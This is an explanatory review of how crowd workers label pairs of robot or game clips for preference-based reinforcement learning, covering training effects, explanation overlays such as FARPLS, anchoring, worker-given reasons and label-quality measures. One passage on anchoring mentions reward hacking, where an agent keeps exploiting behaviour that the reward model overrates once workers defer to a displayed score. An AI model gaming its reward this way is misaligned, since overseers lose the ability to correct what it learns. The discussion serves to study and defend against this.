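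### Whether training changes the preference itself

When researchers train workers to choose by a rule, the labels may reflect that training instead of the workers' own judgement, which would make collecting them pointless.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they don't try to alter a person's reward function, only how the person uses it to choose between clips. The distinction is sensible, because someone who thinks reaching the destination is worth $50 and each move costs $1 can honestly say that clip B had the better outcome but clip A showed better decisions. In training, workers learn which of these judgements to report.

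The results fit this reply, within limits. If the lessons had only taught workers more about the van's rewards, their answers should have fitted both preference models better. Instead, the answers of workers trained in partial return moved closer to that model and further from the regret model. But the researchers had assigned the rewards, and every worker used the same list of costs, so the experiments couldn't show whether training would also change values people already held, such as how close a robot should come to a child.

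On the van task, workers trained in regret rated their agreement with the rule at 6.3 out of 7, while those trained in partial return rated theirs at 4.2. The second group followed a rule that they often thought was wrong. This does no harm if the algorithm treats the labels as descriptions of immediate outcomes only, but it would be misleading to present them as the workers' own preferences.

The reply doesn't cover instructions about what to value. When Christiano and colleagues told contractors to prefer an Ant that stood upright, they added a goal of their own. That is reasonable when a company pays workers to help train its robot for a purpose the company has chosen, but it undermines research into how the public would like robots to behave.

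Untrained workers may not report their true preferences either. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it the norms they thought it should have.

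## Explanations shown to the worker

A worker who understands the question can still judge only what the clip shows. An explanation overlay, added on or beside the clip, supplies some of the missing information. OpenAI's white lines, which helped people judge depth, are a very simple overlay. A caption reading "the left clip is better" would also count as one, but it would make most of the judgement for the worker.

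What an overlay conveys determines both what a program must know to produce it and how it can mislead.

| What the overlay conveys | Example | What the program needs | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about the scene | Lines that show depth, or a description of the room | Knowledge of the scene | Hardly at all, if the facts are right |
| Measurements of the behaviour | Number of collisions, length of the path | Sensor or simulator data | The worker may overlook whatever nobody measured |
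| The agent's attention or plan | Shading on the objects that influenced its choice | Access to the agent's neural network | The worker may judge the agent instead of the clip |
| The system's own verdict | A predicted reward for each clip | A reward model or the true reward | The worker may copy it |

The boundaries aren't sharp. A count of collisions is a measurement, but printing the higher count in red comes close to a verdict.

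### The score on an Atari screen

Atari games display the score on screen, so it is part of the bare video and not an overlay, although it serves the same purpose. If a researcher removed the score from the picture and printed it next to the clip, it would count as an overlay.

The game score wouldn't be a very good explanation to show the worker, because it is a running total. An agent late in a game may have thousands of points and one that has just started almost none, whatever either does in the 1.7-second clip. The score therefore reflects the agent's history, which the contractors in 2017 had instructions to ignore. The points gained during the clip would be more useful, but that is roughly what the synthetic labeller used, and a worker who read the number could answer without watching the play.

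When Christiano and colleagues blacked out the score to stop the reward model from using it, they also blacked out the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro. They list this masking among the changes to the agent's environment but don't say whether it also applied to the clips the contractors saw. If the contractors could see the score, they may have based some of their labels on it instead of judging the agent's behaviour. The Enduro results suggest this wasn't common, because the contractors there rewarded progress that hadn't yet earned any points.

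Any overlay a researcher adds should likewise appear only on the worker's copy of the clip. If it also appears in the frames given to the reward model, the model can learn to rely on it and will then predict rewards poorly when it is missing.

### FARPLS: measurements beside the video

*FARPLS* (Lyu, Das and colleagues, 2024) reports the most detailed test of overlays for comparing robot videos. The researchers, who built a labelling website of the same name, first interviewed 12 people aged 19 to 28, most of whom knew little about robotics. Each had just compared 36 pairs of videos on a plain page modelled on the 2017 interface. The videos showed a simulated robot arm picking up one of six cans and putting it in a bin. The participants then watched a recording of their own screen and recalled what they had been thinking.

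Many participants had trouble deciding what to look for. One man first considered knocking a can over a serious fault, then changed his mind when he saw the robot pick up a fallen can, so his early and late labels followed different rules. Another participant missed a light collision between a can and the table. Nobody spent more than 22 minutes on the work, but a third participant called it "incredibly tedious".

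Lyu and colleagues used these interviews and earlier research to list 11 features that people might care about. Collisions, distances and contact force concern safety, while speed, path length, time and power use concern efficiency. The other four are the smoothness of the arm's speed, the smoothness of its path, the angle between the can and the gripper, and where the gripper holds the can.

FARPLS has two kinds of overlay for these features. Buttons below the videos mark keyframes, moments such as a collision, the can's highest point or its release. Workers can hover over a button to see a thumbnail, or click it to replay the moment in a loop. If the moment occurs in both runs, the two loops play side by side.

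The other overlay is a chart of whatever is most unusual about each run. For every feature, the program calculates how far the run is from the average:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the run's value, μ is the average over all runs and σ is their standard deviation. Suppose the can travels 1.0 metre on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the task takes 6 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1. A run with a path of 1.3 metres and a time of 7 seconds has a z of 3 for path length and 1 for time, so the program charts path length. The chart shows the spread of path lengths over all runs, with a green band around the average, a red line for this run and a blue line for the other run in the pair. This helps the worker tell whether 1.3 metres is long, which is hard to judge from two videos.

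Contact force and power use, like the torques in the 2017 robot tasks, aren't visible in the video. The program adds up how far every joint turns as a rough substitute for measuring power use.

Besides the overlays, the website chooses the order of the pairs, starting with runs that clearly differ. It also repeats an old pair after the first 15 pairs and then after every ten. Workers who give the same answer as before see a message praising their care, and those who don't are asked whether they are tired.

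### Results from 42 participants

Lyu and colleagues then recruited 42 other people and assigned them at random to two groups of 21. One group used FARPLS, and the other had only the two videos and a progress bar. Everyone labelled 105 different pairs and ten repeats. The last five rows of the table are ratings from 1 to 7.

| | Plain videos | FARPLS | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency on the repeats | 0.79 | 0.89 | Yes |
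| Total labelling time | 1,350 seconds | 1,877 seconds | Yes |
| Mental load | 3.28 | 3.00 | No |
| Confidence in the labels | 4.81 | 5.29 | No |
| Ease of setting criteria | 4.67 | 5.62 | Yes |
| Boredom | 4.95 | 4.19 | Yes |
| Feeling of overlooking details | 4.00 | 3.90 | No |

People using FARPLS repeated their earlier answer on about one more pair in ten than the other group did, but they took 39% longer, or about five seconds more per pair. At Prolific's minimum of $8 an hour, the extra time would cost only about one cent per label, but in the same time the other group could have labelled about 40 more pairs. Nobody trained a reward model on either set of labels, so we can't tell whether the time would have been better spent on more consistent labels or on more labels. Kompatscher and colleagues did train agents on labels collected with their group interface, and a similar test of FARPLS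 would be more useful than another survey.

The lack of a significant difference in mental load is encouraging, but a study with 21 people in each group could easily miss a modest one. The FARPLS group gave an average rating of 3.86 (standard deviation 2.13) when asked whether the extra information stopped them from observing details in the videos. Lyu and colleagues conclude that it didn't, but with answers this spread out, it probably did for some people.

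The interviews afterwards produced the best evidence that plain videos leave things out. In the group without overlays, 18 of the 21 participants had neglected power use, 14 contact force and 8 the angle between can and gripper, though all had considered collisions. Lyu and colleagues suspect that this group was overconfident, since it was less consistent but not significantly less confident. That may be too harsh, because nobody could have seen the power use, and a person can be confident about a choice based on what was visible.

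### What the FARPLS study leaves open

The participants were students, researchers and engineers, not anonymous crowd workers. A host explained the task to each of them, and each session lasted 90 to 120 minutes. Crowd workers paid a fixed fee would have less reason to open thumbnails.

The higher self-consistency doesn't show that the labels were more accurate, because the study had no reference for which run was better. A worker who always picked the shorter path on the chart would be perfectly consistent, even if the robot that took it had hit two cans.

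The videos may also have favoured overlays, because fine measurements matter most when obvious differences are missing. Every run in the collection succeeded, so participants never had to distinguish a robot that placed its can from one that dropped it.

Lyu and colleagues also tested the overlays only in combination with the pair ordering and the messages, so any of the three could have made people more consistent. The ordering is a particular problem because the study drew each repeat at random from all the pairs labelled so far, which gave early pairs more chances to come up. On average, the first 15 pairs would have supplied about 3.5 of the ten repeats. FARPLS was designed to put clearly different runs first, so its repeats probably included more easy pairs. If people always repeated their answers on those 15 pairs, and the remaining pairs were correspondingly harder, the ordering alone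 could raise self-consistency from 0.79 to about 0.84, which is half of the improvement.

### Displaying the reward itself

With FARPLS, the worker decides how much each measurement matters. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested an overlay that also weighs the measurements for the worker, using the delivery van and its known gains and costs. The workers came from Mechanical Turk, were based in the United States and had approval rates of at least 99%. Each was shown between 35 and 50 pairs of routes and asked, "Which shows better behavior?"

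One group saw each route's partial return, called the "score", with a breakdown of what had earned or cost money. Another saw each route's regret, called the "opportunity cost", with the two totals used to calculate it. A control group saw only the routes. After the researchers removed workers who had misunderstood the task, 39 remained in the partial return group, 43 in the regret group and 42 in the control group.

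Nobody told the workers to base their choices on the figures. All three groups had seen scores and opportunity costs while learning to drive the van, so the control group knew what these were. The groups differed in whether the figures were on the screen when they chose.

| Figure displayed | Labels that matched it in the control group | Labels that matched it when displayed |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
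| Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |

Both effects were significant, and the match rates were about as high as those the same researchers later got by training workers for the van task. But a quarter of the labels contradicted the number on the screen, so the workers weren't simply copying it.

The researchers also trained reward functions on the labels and counted how often the van drove nearly perfectly, which they defined as getting more than 90% of the way from random driving to the best possible. The van did this more often with labels from the regret display than with the control labels. Labels from the partial return display also did better than the control labels at every training set size except the largest, where the two were equal.

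However, the groups judged different mixes of pairs. Pairs in which one route ended early made up about 46% of the labels in the partial return group and 41% in the regret group, but only 21% in the control group. An early ending means the van either reached its destination or hit a sheep, so the better route is usually obvious. Easier pairs may therefore account for part of the increase. The researchers also lost the data from the workers they had excluded, and don't know how many there were.

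In practice, this overlay couldn't be used to find out what people want, because a program needs the true reward to display a clip's partial return, and with the true reward it can train the agent without any labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept. It shows that a number on the screen can change people's choices considerably, even when they aren't told to follow it. A wrong number would probably change their choices too, but the experiment didn't test this.

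The robotics paper *Residual Reward Models* (2025) had five volunteers compare animations with each segment's total reward displayed above it, only as a reference for pairs they couldn't decide on. The paper reports that in one kind of comparison, most of them preferred the segment with the lower total, because high-scoring behaviour can look clumsy or indirect. Five volunteers are too few to show how often people go against the displayed reward. When volunteers do use the reward to settle a pair they couldn't decide on, the resulting label doesn't reflect their own preference, because they had none.

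### Explaining the agent instead of the clip

Most research on explanations for reinforcement learning aims to help people understand an agent. A common tool is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that most affect the agent's output. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) made saliency maps by changing one thing in the agent's input, such as removing a tank, and measuring how much the agent's predicted score changed. Objects that caused bigger changes appeared brighter.

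Saliency maps can reveal what an agent relies on when a video alone can't. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), 31 students watched two agents play Breakout almost identically. One had learned to rely on "hint pixels", extra marks on the screen that the other didn't use. After the plain videos, 67.7% of the students thought this agent was mainly watching the ball, but after they saw the same videos with saliency maps, 67.7% said it was watching the hint pixels.

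People can also match a saliency map to the behaviour it came from. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), participants watched a clip of Pacman and judged whether three frames of a saliency map belonged to it. Their accuracy, measured as the area under a curve, was 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Anderson and colleagues tested understanding more thoroughly, with 124 people at Oregon State University who had never taken an AI course and weren't studying computer science. The agent played a simple war game with tanks, forts and towns. At 14 points, participants predicted what the agent would attack, then saw its choice. One group got no explanation, one got saliency maps, one got "reward bars" and one got both.

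The reward bars split the agent's forecast of its future score into six parts, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q₆(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the score it will collect after taking action a in situation s. If an attack is expected to earn 80 points for damaging an enemy and lose 30 for harming friends, the total is 50, and the bars show the gain and the loss separately.

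At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions. Only the group with both explanations did significantly better than the group with none. When the researchers combined groups, people who had seen reward bars did significantly better than those who hadn't, while the advantage for saliency maps was not significant. Eight participants, all of whom had seen the reward bars, noticed that the agent wrongly predicted penalties for hitting friends even when it attacked enemies. How well participants predicted the agent's next move depended heavily on the situation, and no group improved over the session.

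These gains in understanding don't necessarily produce better labels. If the two Breakout agents play equally well in a pair of clips, the right answer is "tie". A worker who knows about the hint pixels may instead pick the agent that doesn't rely on them, and would be right to trust it more on a new screen. But the reward model scores what happens in the clips, not what the agent was attending to. Training on this label will teach it to score one clip's play higher, based on some other difference between the clips.

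A behaviour summary, which collects a few important moments from many runs, has a similar problem. It might show that a robot often drops cans. This is useful to someone deciding whether to buy the robot, but it is a poor reason to mark down a clip in which the robot drops nothing. The keyframes in FARPLS avoid this problem because they come only from the clips the worker is comparing.

Reward bars are also harder to use in clip comparison than in the war game, where the agent learned from a known reward already divided into types. An agent trained from labels learns only from a reward model's estimate, so the bars would show the worker the system's own assessment of the clips, divided into parts.

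More recent work still tends to measure understanding. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) tested whether explanations helped people identify why an agent had failed, and whether they made people more satisfied, more trusting of the agent and less likely to find the task demanding. Of the 70 people recruited through Prolific, 37 were randomly assigned to receive explanations. Identifying the causes of failure would be useful to someone who repairs agents, but extra trust could be a drawback for someone who labels clips if it makes them more generous to behaviour they would otherwise have questioned.

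### How an overlay could lead to a better agent

Adding a display of power use to clips of a real robot arm will improve the trained agent only if the bare clips hide something that matters. The hand in front of the object and the features neglected in the FARPLS study are good evidence that clips often do. But hidden information isn't always important to the viewer. Some of the 12 people Lyu and colleagues interviewed said they would ignore certain technical measurements even if they had them. If the robot's owner cares about power use and the workers don't, the workers will need instructions on how much weight to give it.

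The display must also be correct and mean what the worker thinks it means. FARPLS's power figure measures how far the joints turn, not how hard the motors work, so an arm holding a heavy load without moving would seem to use no power. Its collision buttons don't distinguish a light touch from a hard knock, and one participant in the trial asked for a measure of severity.

Workers then need time to use what they see. The FARPLS group needed about five extra seconds per pair and got faster with practice. Anderson and colleagues allowed eight minutes for most decisions, about a hundred times as long as the contractors spent on a clip comparison in 2017. An explanation that takes minutes to absorb would have to improve the labels a great deal to justify the extra time.

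The last condition, which people seldom mention, is that the reward model must be able to detect whatever changed the worker's mind. If it takes in motor commands, it can learn that workers dislike high power. If it takes in only camera images, two clips may look identical to it but have opposite labels. At best, it will treat these labels as noise, and at worst it will reward something visible that tends to accompany low power, such as slow movement, and the agent will learn to move more slowly than it needs to. The remedy is to give the reward model, as a separate input, the same measurement that the worker sees.

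### Anchoring

All of this assumes that workers use the overlay to form their own judgements. The main objection is that they may adopt the system's assessment instead. Anchoring is the psychological term for people's tendency to keep their judgements too close to a figure or answer they have already seen.

Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, tested explanations with people who labelled examples chosen by a classifier, a program that sorts things into categories. Some participants only gave labels, some also saw the classifier's prediction, and some saw the prediction with an explanation of which features had influenced it. The explanations helped people judge how far to trust the classifier and encouraged richer feedback, but they also anchored people towards its judgement and made the work more demanding. These effects depended on how much a person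 knew about the task and about AI, and on how much they enjoyed thinking hard.

Earlier research seems to point the other way. Ghai and colleagues cite a study by Rosenthal and Dey in which people labelled more accurately when they saw some context and the system's prediction, which they only had to confirm or reject. That study used a questionnaire, and no program learned from the answers.

A simple formula shows how both results can be true. Let a be the chance that a worker answers correctly alone, d the chance that the displayed verdict is correct, and f the chance that the worker follows the display without thinking:

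accuracy = f × d + (1 − f) × a

Suppose a worker is right 80% of the time alone and follows the display half the time.

| Chance that the verdict is correct | Accuracy with the verdict displayed |
|---|---|
| 95% | 87.5% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 65% |
| 20% | 50% |

Displaying a good verdict raises accuracy, but many verdicts in clip comparison are likely to be bad, and displaying those lowers it. The program usually selects pairs on which its reward models disagree, and a verdict on those pairs may be little better than chance. In this example, displaying such a verdict would cut accuracy from 80% to 65%.

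Even the top row is of limited use. Copying a correct verdict raises accuracy, but the reward model learns little from a label it would have predicted anyway.

Anchoring would also weaken the protection against reward hacking, because that protection depends on workers marking down behaviour that the reward model overrates. If they see the model's high score with the clip, some will defer to it, and the agent will keep behaving the same way. Different workers would see the same score and make the same mistake, so comparing their answers wouldn't expose it.

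The simplest defence is not to display a verdict, as Kompatscher and colleagues chose. Depth lines and collision thumbnails are much safer because workers still have to judge the behaviour themselves. FARPLS's charts are somewhere in between. They don't pick a winner, but they draw attention to the feature with the highest z-score, which is only the most unusual one. A robot that grips a can unusually low may be doing nothing wrong. The green band around the average may also lead workers to equate normal behaviour with good behaviour, although an exceptionally smooth run would fall outside it too.

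Another option is to ask for an answer before revealing the overlay. Anderson and colleagues similarly had participants predict each attack before seeing the explanation. In a clip comparison, the worker could first choose between the clips without the overlay, then see the overlay and keep or change the answer. This takes longer, but it records which labels the overlay changed.

A researcher who does want to display a verdict can measure how often workers follow it by including a few pairs with a known answer, some shown without a verdict and some with a deliberately wrong one. When the verdict is always wrong, d is zero and the formula reduces to (1 − f) × a. If workers are right on 80% of these pairs without a verdict and on 50% with a wrong one, then 1 − f is 0.5 / 0.8, so they follow the verdict about 38% of the time. The researcher would have to discard those labels and tell the workers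 afterwards that some verdicts were deliberately wrong.

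## Explanations given by the worker

Besides receiving information from an overlay, the worker can give a rationale, or reason for a choice, by writing it out, ticking a tag or marking the picture. Two clips nearly always differ in several ways, so without a rationale the algorithm has to infer which difference decided the choice.

Suppose in clip A a robot moves down a corridor at 0.5 metres per second and touches nobody. In clip B it moves at 1 metre per second and bumps into a person. The worker picks clip A. This could mean that collisions are bad, that speed is bad, or both. A simple reward model might multiply the speed by one weight and the number of collisions by another. If both weights start at zero, training on this label lowers both, so the model penalises fast movement too. More labels won't correct this if the fast robot always hits somebody.

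The worker might also give a reason, such as "because it didn't bump into anyone". *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) treats every feature that a person leaves out of the reason as irrelevant to that choice. The program copies the pair, swaps the irrelevant features between the two options and keeps the label. This table applies the idea to the robots for a single training step.

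| Pair | Preferred clip | Rejected clip | Change in speed weight | Change in collision weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shown to the worker | 0.5 m/s, no collision | 1.0 m/s, one collision | −0.25 | −0.50 |
| Added by the program | 1.0 m/s, no collision | 0.5 m/s, one collision | +0.25 | −0.50 |
| Both | | | 0 | −1.00 |

The changes to the speed weight cancel out, so only the collision is penalised. If a task has six features and the worker names two, one answer can produce up to 15 extra pairs.

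But reading so much into what a worker doesn't mention is risky. Suppose the worker had written only "it was slower" because the collision seemed too obvious to mention. The program would then have swapped the collisions, and the reward model would have learned, from an invented label, to score a slow robot that hits a person above a fast one that doesn't.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) shows that an algorithm can learn the wrong basis for people's preferences when they give no reasons. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to pick up the larger of two cubes, which was always red during training. Swapping the colours cut the accuracy of an image-based reward model from 83% to 17%, because the model had mostly learned to favour red.

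### Marking the picture

In *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Guan, Verma and colleagues (2020) describe a system called EXPAND. A trainer watches a replay of the agent's play, judges single actions as good or bad rather than comparing clips, and explains these judgements by drawing boxes around the objects that matter. If a driving agent brakes correctly, for example, the trainer might box the stop sign.

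The program makes five copies of each judged picture and blurs everything outside the boxes, by a different amount in each copy. The agent trains on these copies with the same judgement as the original. An extra loss term penalises differences between the agent's forecasts for the original and the copies:

invariance loss = average of |Q(original, a) − Q(blurred copy, a)|

Q is the agent's forecast for action a, as in the reward bars, and the average runs over all actions and copies. If blurring the scenery changes the forecasts, the agent is relying on something the trainer considers irrelevant, and training reduces that reliance.

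The agents also learned from each game's score, so the human feedback was only a supplement. In most of the tests, a program supplied both the judgements and the boxes. On a simple taxi game and on Pong, agents given boxes needed about 35% less feedback to play nearly perfectly. On Montezuma's Revenge, boxes gave no advantage over judgements alone. Blurring whole pictures or cropping them at random didn't help, so the benefit must come from the boxes showing which parts to leave sharp.

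The only human trainers were three graduate students, who taught an agent to play Enduro in sessions of up to 30 minutes. They gave an average of 2,026 judgements with boxes and 2,405 without, but the agent still learned significantly better with boxes. Adding boxes reduced the number of judgements by only 16%, but drawing them all by hand would have taken longer. The program detected and tracked the lanes and cars, so the students mostly had to deselect irrelevant ones. Each judgement and its boxes also applied to the frames from 2 to 0.2 seconds earlier. Boxes would take more work in a task for which no good object detector exists.

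The worker could explain the collision in the corridor by drawing a box around the person the robot hit, but boxes wouldn't work for speed, which has no location in the picture.

### Turning sentences into moments

Workers can describe speed in words. *PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024) uses a language model to connect those words to moments in a clip.

1. The worker picks a clip and can write down why.
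2. GPT-4 receives the text, a short description of the task and a list of features: distance to the goal, distance to humans, and speed. For each relevant feature, it reports whether the worker approved of the robot's behaviour and whether the feature's value was high or low.
3. A program searches the chosen clip for the short stretch where that feature was highest or lowest.
4. Training raises the reward model's scores for stretches the worker approved of and lowers them for stretches the worker criticised.

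The loss adds two terms to the usual one:

loss = preference loss − α₊ × (predicted reward of approved stretches) + α₋ × (predicted reward of criticised stretches)

The two α values set how much the reasons count. The paper's equations give these terms the opposite signs, which would punish approved behaviour, but the accompanying text makes the intention clear. The model's last layer keeps every score between −1 and 1, so the extra terms can't push scores up or down without limit.

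One worker preferred a robot that "stayed a longer distance away from hitting anything and moved at a slower pace". GPT-4 converted this into approval of a large distance to humans and disapproval of high speed, which is a fair reading. But the program searches only the chosen clip, so it would penalise the fastest moment of the robot the worker had praised for being slow. The same problem arises in the corridor example if the worker writes that the robot in clip A hit nobody. The program rewards the moment in clip A when the robot was furthest from people, but the collision is in clip B, so only the ordinary label penalises it.

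Holk and colleagues first used a synthetic labeller that made errors 10% of the time. On two simulated robot tasks, agents learned faster from 200 answers with reasons than from 400 without. On the Cheetah task, however, the reasons concerned forward speed, which is most of what the task rewards, so they nearly revealed the reward. With 200 queries on Cheetah, an agent given only reasons reached a final reward of 635, compared with 2,378 for one given both reasons and choices.

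They then tested the method with 43 crowd workers from Mechanical Turk, excluding three who failed an attention check and leaving two groups of 20. Each worker compared 20 pairs of videos of a simulated robot moving between three people to reach a star. Workers imagined themselves as the people and judged both their own comfort and the robot's success. Only one group could add reasons for their judgments. The agent trained on that group's 400 answers reached a reward just above 0.8, while the agent trained on the other group's answers reached about 0.6.

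This is the most direct evidence that reasons given by crowd workers can improve an agent. However, the study compared only one group of 20 with another, and it measured reward, not people's opinion of the trained robots.

Workers who had a preference left the text box empty about 39% of the time. When they wrote something, GPT-4's interpretation matched a human reader's 86% of the time for the feature, 77% for approval or disapproval, and 80% for whether the value was high or low. These percentages are consistent with a sample as small as 35 features. About 12% of the time, GPT-4 reported a feature the worker never mentioned.

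Holk and colleagues point out that most of the errors still agreed with the goal described in GPT-4's instructions. This isn't very reassuring, because it suggests that GPT-4 sometimes filled in the researchers' goal instead of reporting the worker's reason. A current language model would probably make fewer such errors, but a worker's reason can still involve something that isn't on the list of features.

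### Tags as a second training target

*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) uses ready-made tags, which need no language model to interpret. Annotators compared pairs of clips of a simulated off-road robot driving around obstacles to a goal. Both clips in a pair had the same start, goal and obstacles. Annotators picked one clip and ticked every tag that applied, such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness". They gave 350 answers, and 315 of these were used for training. Nayak and colleagues call this "dedicated human annotation" but don't say who the annotators were or how many took part.

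The reward model has a shared first layer and two outputs. One output scores each step, and the other predicts the tags for the preferred clip. Training minimises

loss = L_pref + 0.2 × L_reason + 0.001 × L_reg

L_pref is the usual cross-entropy loss on the choice. L_reason applies the same idea to each tag:

L_reason = −Σ (c ln p + (1 − c) ln(1 − p))

Here c is 1 if the annotator ticked the tag and 0 otherwise, p is the predicted probability of a tick, and the sum runs over all tags. If the model gives a ticked tag a probability of 70%, that tag adds 0.36 to L_reason and 0.07 to the total.

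L_reg, the regularisation term, is the average squared score plus the average squared change in score from one step to the next. It uses no human input. Labels constrain only the sum of the scores over each clip, so a model can fit them with scores that jump wildly between steps. Regularisation favours small, smooth scores.

The agent trained on the task's own reward plus 0.1 or 0.2 times the learned reward. Three annotators then judged matched pairs of runs without knowing which version of the system had produced them. The runs had neutral labels in random order, and annotators could skip a pair. In this table, "success" means reaching the goal without a collision, and "chosen" is how often the annotators preferred that version's runs.

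| Loss terms | Success, weight 0.1 | Chosen, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 | Chosen, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 66.7% | 33.1% | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Preference and reasons | 73.3% | 65.4% | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Preference and regularisation | 75.0% | 68.3% | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| All three | 78.3% | 67.2% | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Adding reasons seems to help compared with the preference loss alone, but when the loss already includes regularisation, reasons make no real difference to the annotators' choices, and success goes up at one weight and down at the other. The full version kept the robot slightly further from obstacles at both weights. With so few training labels, both extra terms may help mainly by stopping the reward model from fitting noise. Regularisation takes no extra work from annotators, so a researcher should try it before paying for reasons.

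The tags may also have had little effect because they influence the scores only through the shared layer. If an annotator ticks "safe clearance", the scoring output still doesn't have to depend on clearance. Hwang and colleagues tested a similar add-on with the red and blue cubes, using the cubes' positions and other measurements instead of images. Adding a loss for reasons raised accuracy on colour-swapped pairs only from 60% to 62%.

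Their own method, ReCouPLe, raised it to 82% by tying the reason to the score. A language model turns the reason into a direction in the reward model's internal space, and ReCouPLe splits each clip's score into a part along that direction and a remainder. Training makes the first part explain the choice and keeps the remainder about equal for both clips. But a program supplied all the reasons, and in this test the reason was always that the cube was larger. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy or costly to collect.

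### What a reason costs

The PREDILECT simulations suggest that a label with a reason is worth two plain labels. If so, asking for the reason saves time only if giving it takes less time than making the choice. Comparing two short clips takes a few seconds, in which a worker could tick a tag but could hardly type a sentence. Judging a whole Minecraft episode took about five minutes, so writing a reason would add a much smaller share of time.

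Holk and colleagues paid about $10 an hour for sessions of about 25 minutes, including the tutorial and survey, or roughly 21 cents per comparison. They don't report separate times for the two groups.

Peng and colleagues compared times using 36 Prolific participants in three groups of 12. Each participant judged 30 pairs of mushrooms, rather than video clips, using scoring rules the researchers supplied. People who also compared the mushrooms feature by feature took significantly longer than those who only chose between them, and found the work more frustrating. A third group compared features and also described which ones mattered, yet didn't take significantly longer than the people who only chose. This is puzzling because writing descriptions was extra work, but with 12 people per group, a few fast workers could explain it, so the result doesn't show that descriptions take no extra time.

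A researcher doesn't need a reason for every label. When Hwang and colleagues kept the reasons for only a quarter of the pairs, ReCouPLe's accuracy on the colour-swapped cubes was still 78%, compared with 54% for a standard reward model without reasons. If a choice takes 4 seconds and a typed reason takes 20, each label takes 24 seconds when workers always give a reason, but only 9 on average when they give one for every fourth choice.

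### Reasons made up after the choice

People may not know why they chose a clip. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, recounts a 1977 experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and people cited differences that didn't exist.

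Wu found that crowd workers also invent reasons for choices they did not make. Fifty Prolific participants each made 20 choices between two replies written by an AI system. After four of these choices, Wu showed them the rejected reply on the next page as the one they had chosen and asked them to justify it. Participants missed 91% of the swaps, and their justifications were as long as those for their real choices. One participant praised the rejected reply as "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors.

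Choices between clips may be less vulnerable to this. The replies were unfamiliar text, and participants couldn't look back at the one they had picked. A worker would probably notice if a clip in which the robot hit nobody were swapped for one in which it hit somebody. Some of Wu's participants also gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they hadn't entirely forgotten it. The experiment shows that people can invent reasons for choices they didn't make, but not how often they invent reasons for choices they did make. In the PREDILECT study, the chosen video stayed on the screen while the worker wrote, which helps memory but also makes it easier to find a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the choice.

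Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often construct the preference itself on the spot. If so, a worker asked to explain a choice may have no earlier reason to report.

An invented reason can still be useful. A worker who clicks on a hunch and then writes that robots shouldn't hit people has expressed a sensible wish. Invented reasons are riskier with methods such as ReCouPLe, which force the reason to explain the choice. If a worker clicks left out of habit and writes "smoother", the reward model will learn to value smoothness from a choice that had nothing to do with it. Features that are easy to name may also gain too much weight compared with those that look wrong but are hard to describe.

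Wu suggests having people state their criteria before they choose. With a simulator, a researcher could also test the stated reason. If the worker blames the collision, the next pair of clips could show two robots moving at the same speed, only one of which hits somebody. Another pair could show robots that differ in speed and hit nobody. A worker who cares about collisions but not speed should pick the robot that hits nobody in the first pair and have no strong preference in the second. At 4 seconds each, these comparisons would probably take less time than typing the reason did, and the researcher could also train the reward model on them.

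## How accurate and consistent crowd labels are

A worker can choose honestly, give a sensible reason and still pick the wrong clip. Researchers use four measures of label quality, and a crowd's labels can score well on one and poorly on another.

| Measure | What it tells the researcher | What it requires | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy | How often labels match a known reference | The task's true reward, or an expert's labels | The reference may not be what people want |
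| Self-consistency | How often a worker repeats an earlier answer | Repeated pairs | A worker can repeat a mistake |
| Inter-worker agreement | How often workers give the same answer | Several workers per pair | Workers can share a mistake |
| Agent performance | How well an agent trained on the labels does the task | A full training run and a way to score it | The score also depends on the learning algorithm |

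Agreement and self-consistency don't reliably show whether labels are accurate. Suppose ten workers compare a clip of a robot hand hovering in front of an object with a clip of one grasping it clumsily. The hovering hand looks better from this camera angle, so all ten pick it, and they pick it again the next day. Their agreement and self-consistency are perfect, but every label is wrong. Now suppose two clips are equally good, one fast and slightly careless, the other slow and careful, and five workers pick each. Agreement is as low as it can be, but together the ten labels correctly train the reward model to score the clips about equally.

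Raw agreement can also look better than it is, because two workers who click left or right at random still agree half the time. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement among many people, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If workers agree 80% of the time and would agree 50% of the time by chance, κ is 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6. Guessing gives a κ of about 0, and perfect agreement gives 1.

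### The Uni-RLHF labels

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, describe a labelling website and a large public collection of crowd labels. They paid about 100 workers aged 18 to 45, from many professions and with no experience in reinforcement learning or robotics. The workers compared 2,000 pairs of clips for each of 29 tasks and 4,000 for a thirtieth, or about 62,000 pairs in total. Clips lasted 4 seconds for walking robots, 3.3 seconds for robot hands and self-driving cars, and 2 seconds for Atari games. Workers could pick left, right or equal, but had no "can't tell" button.

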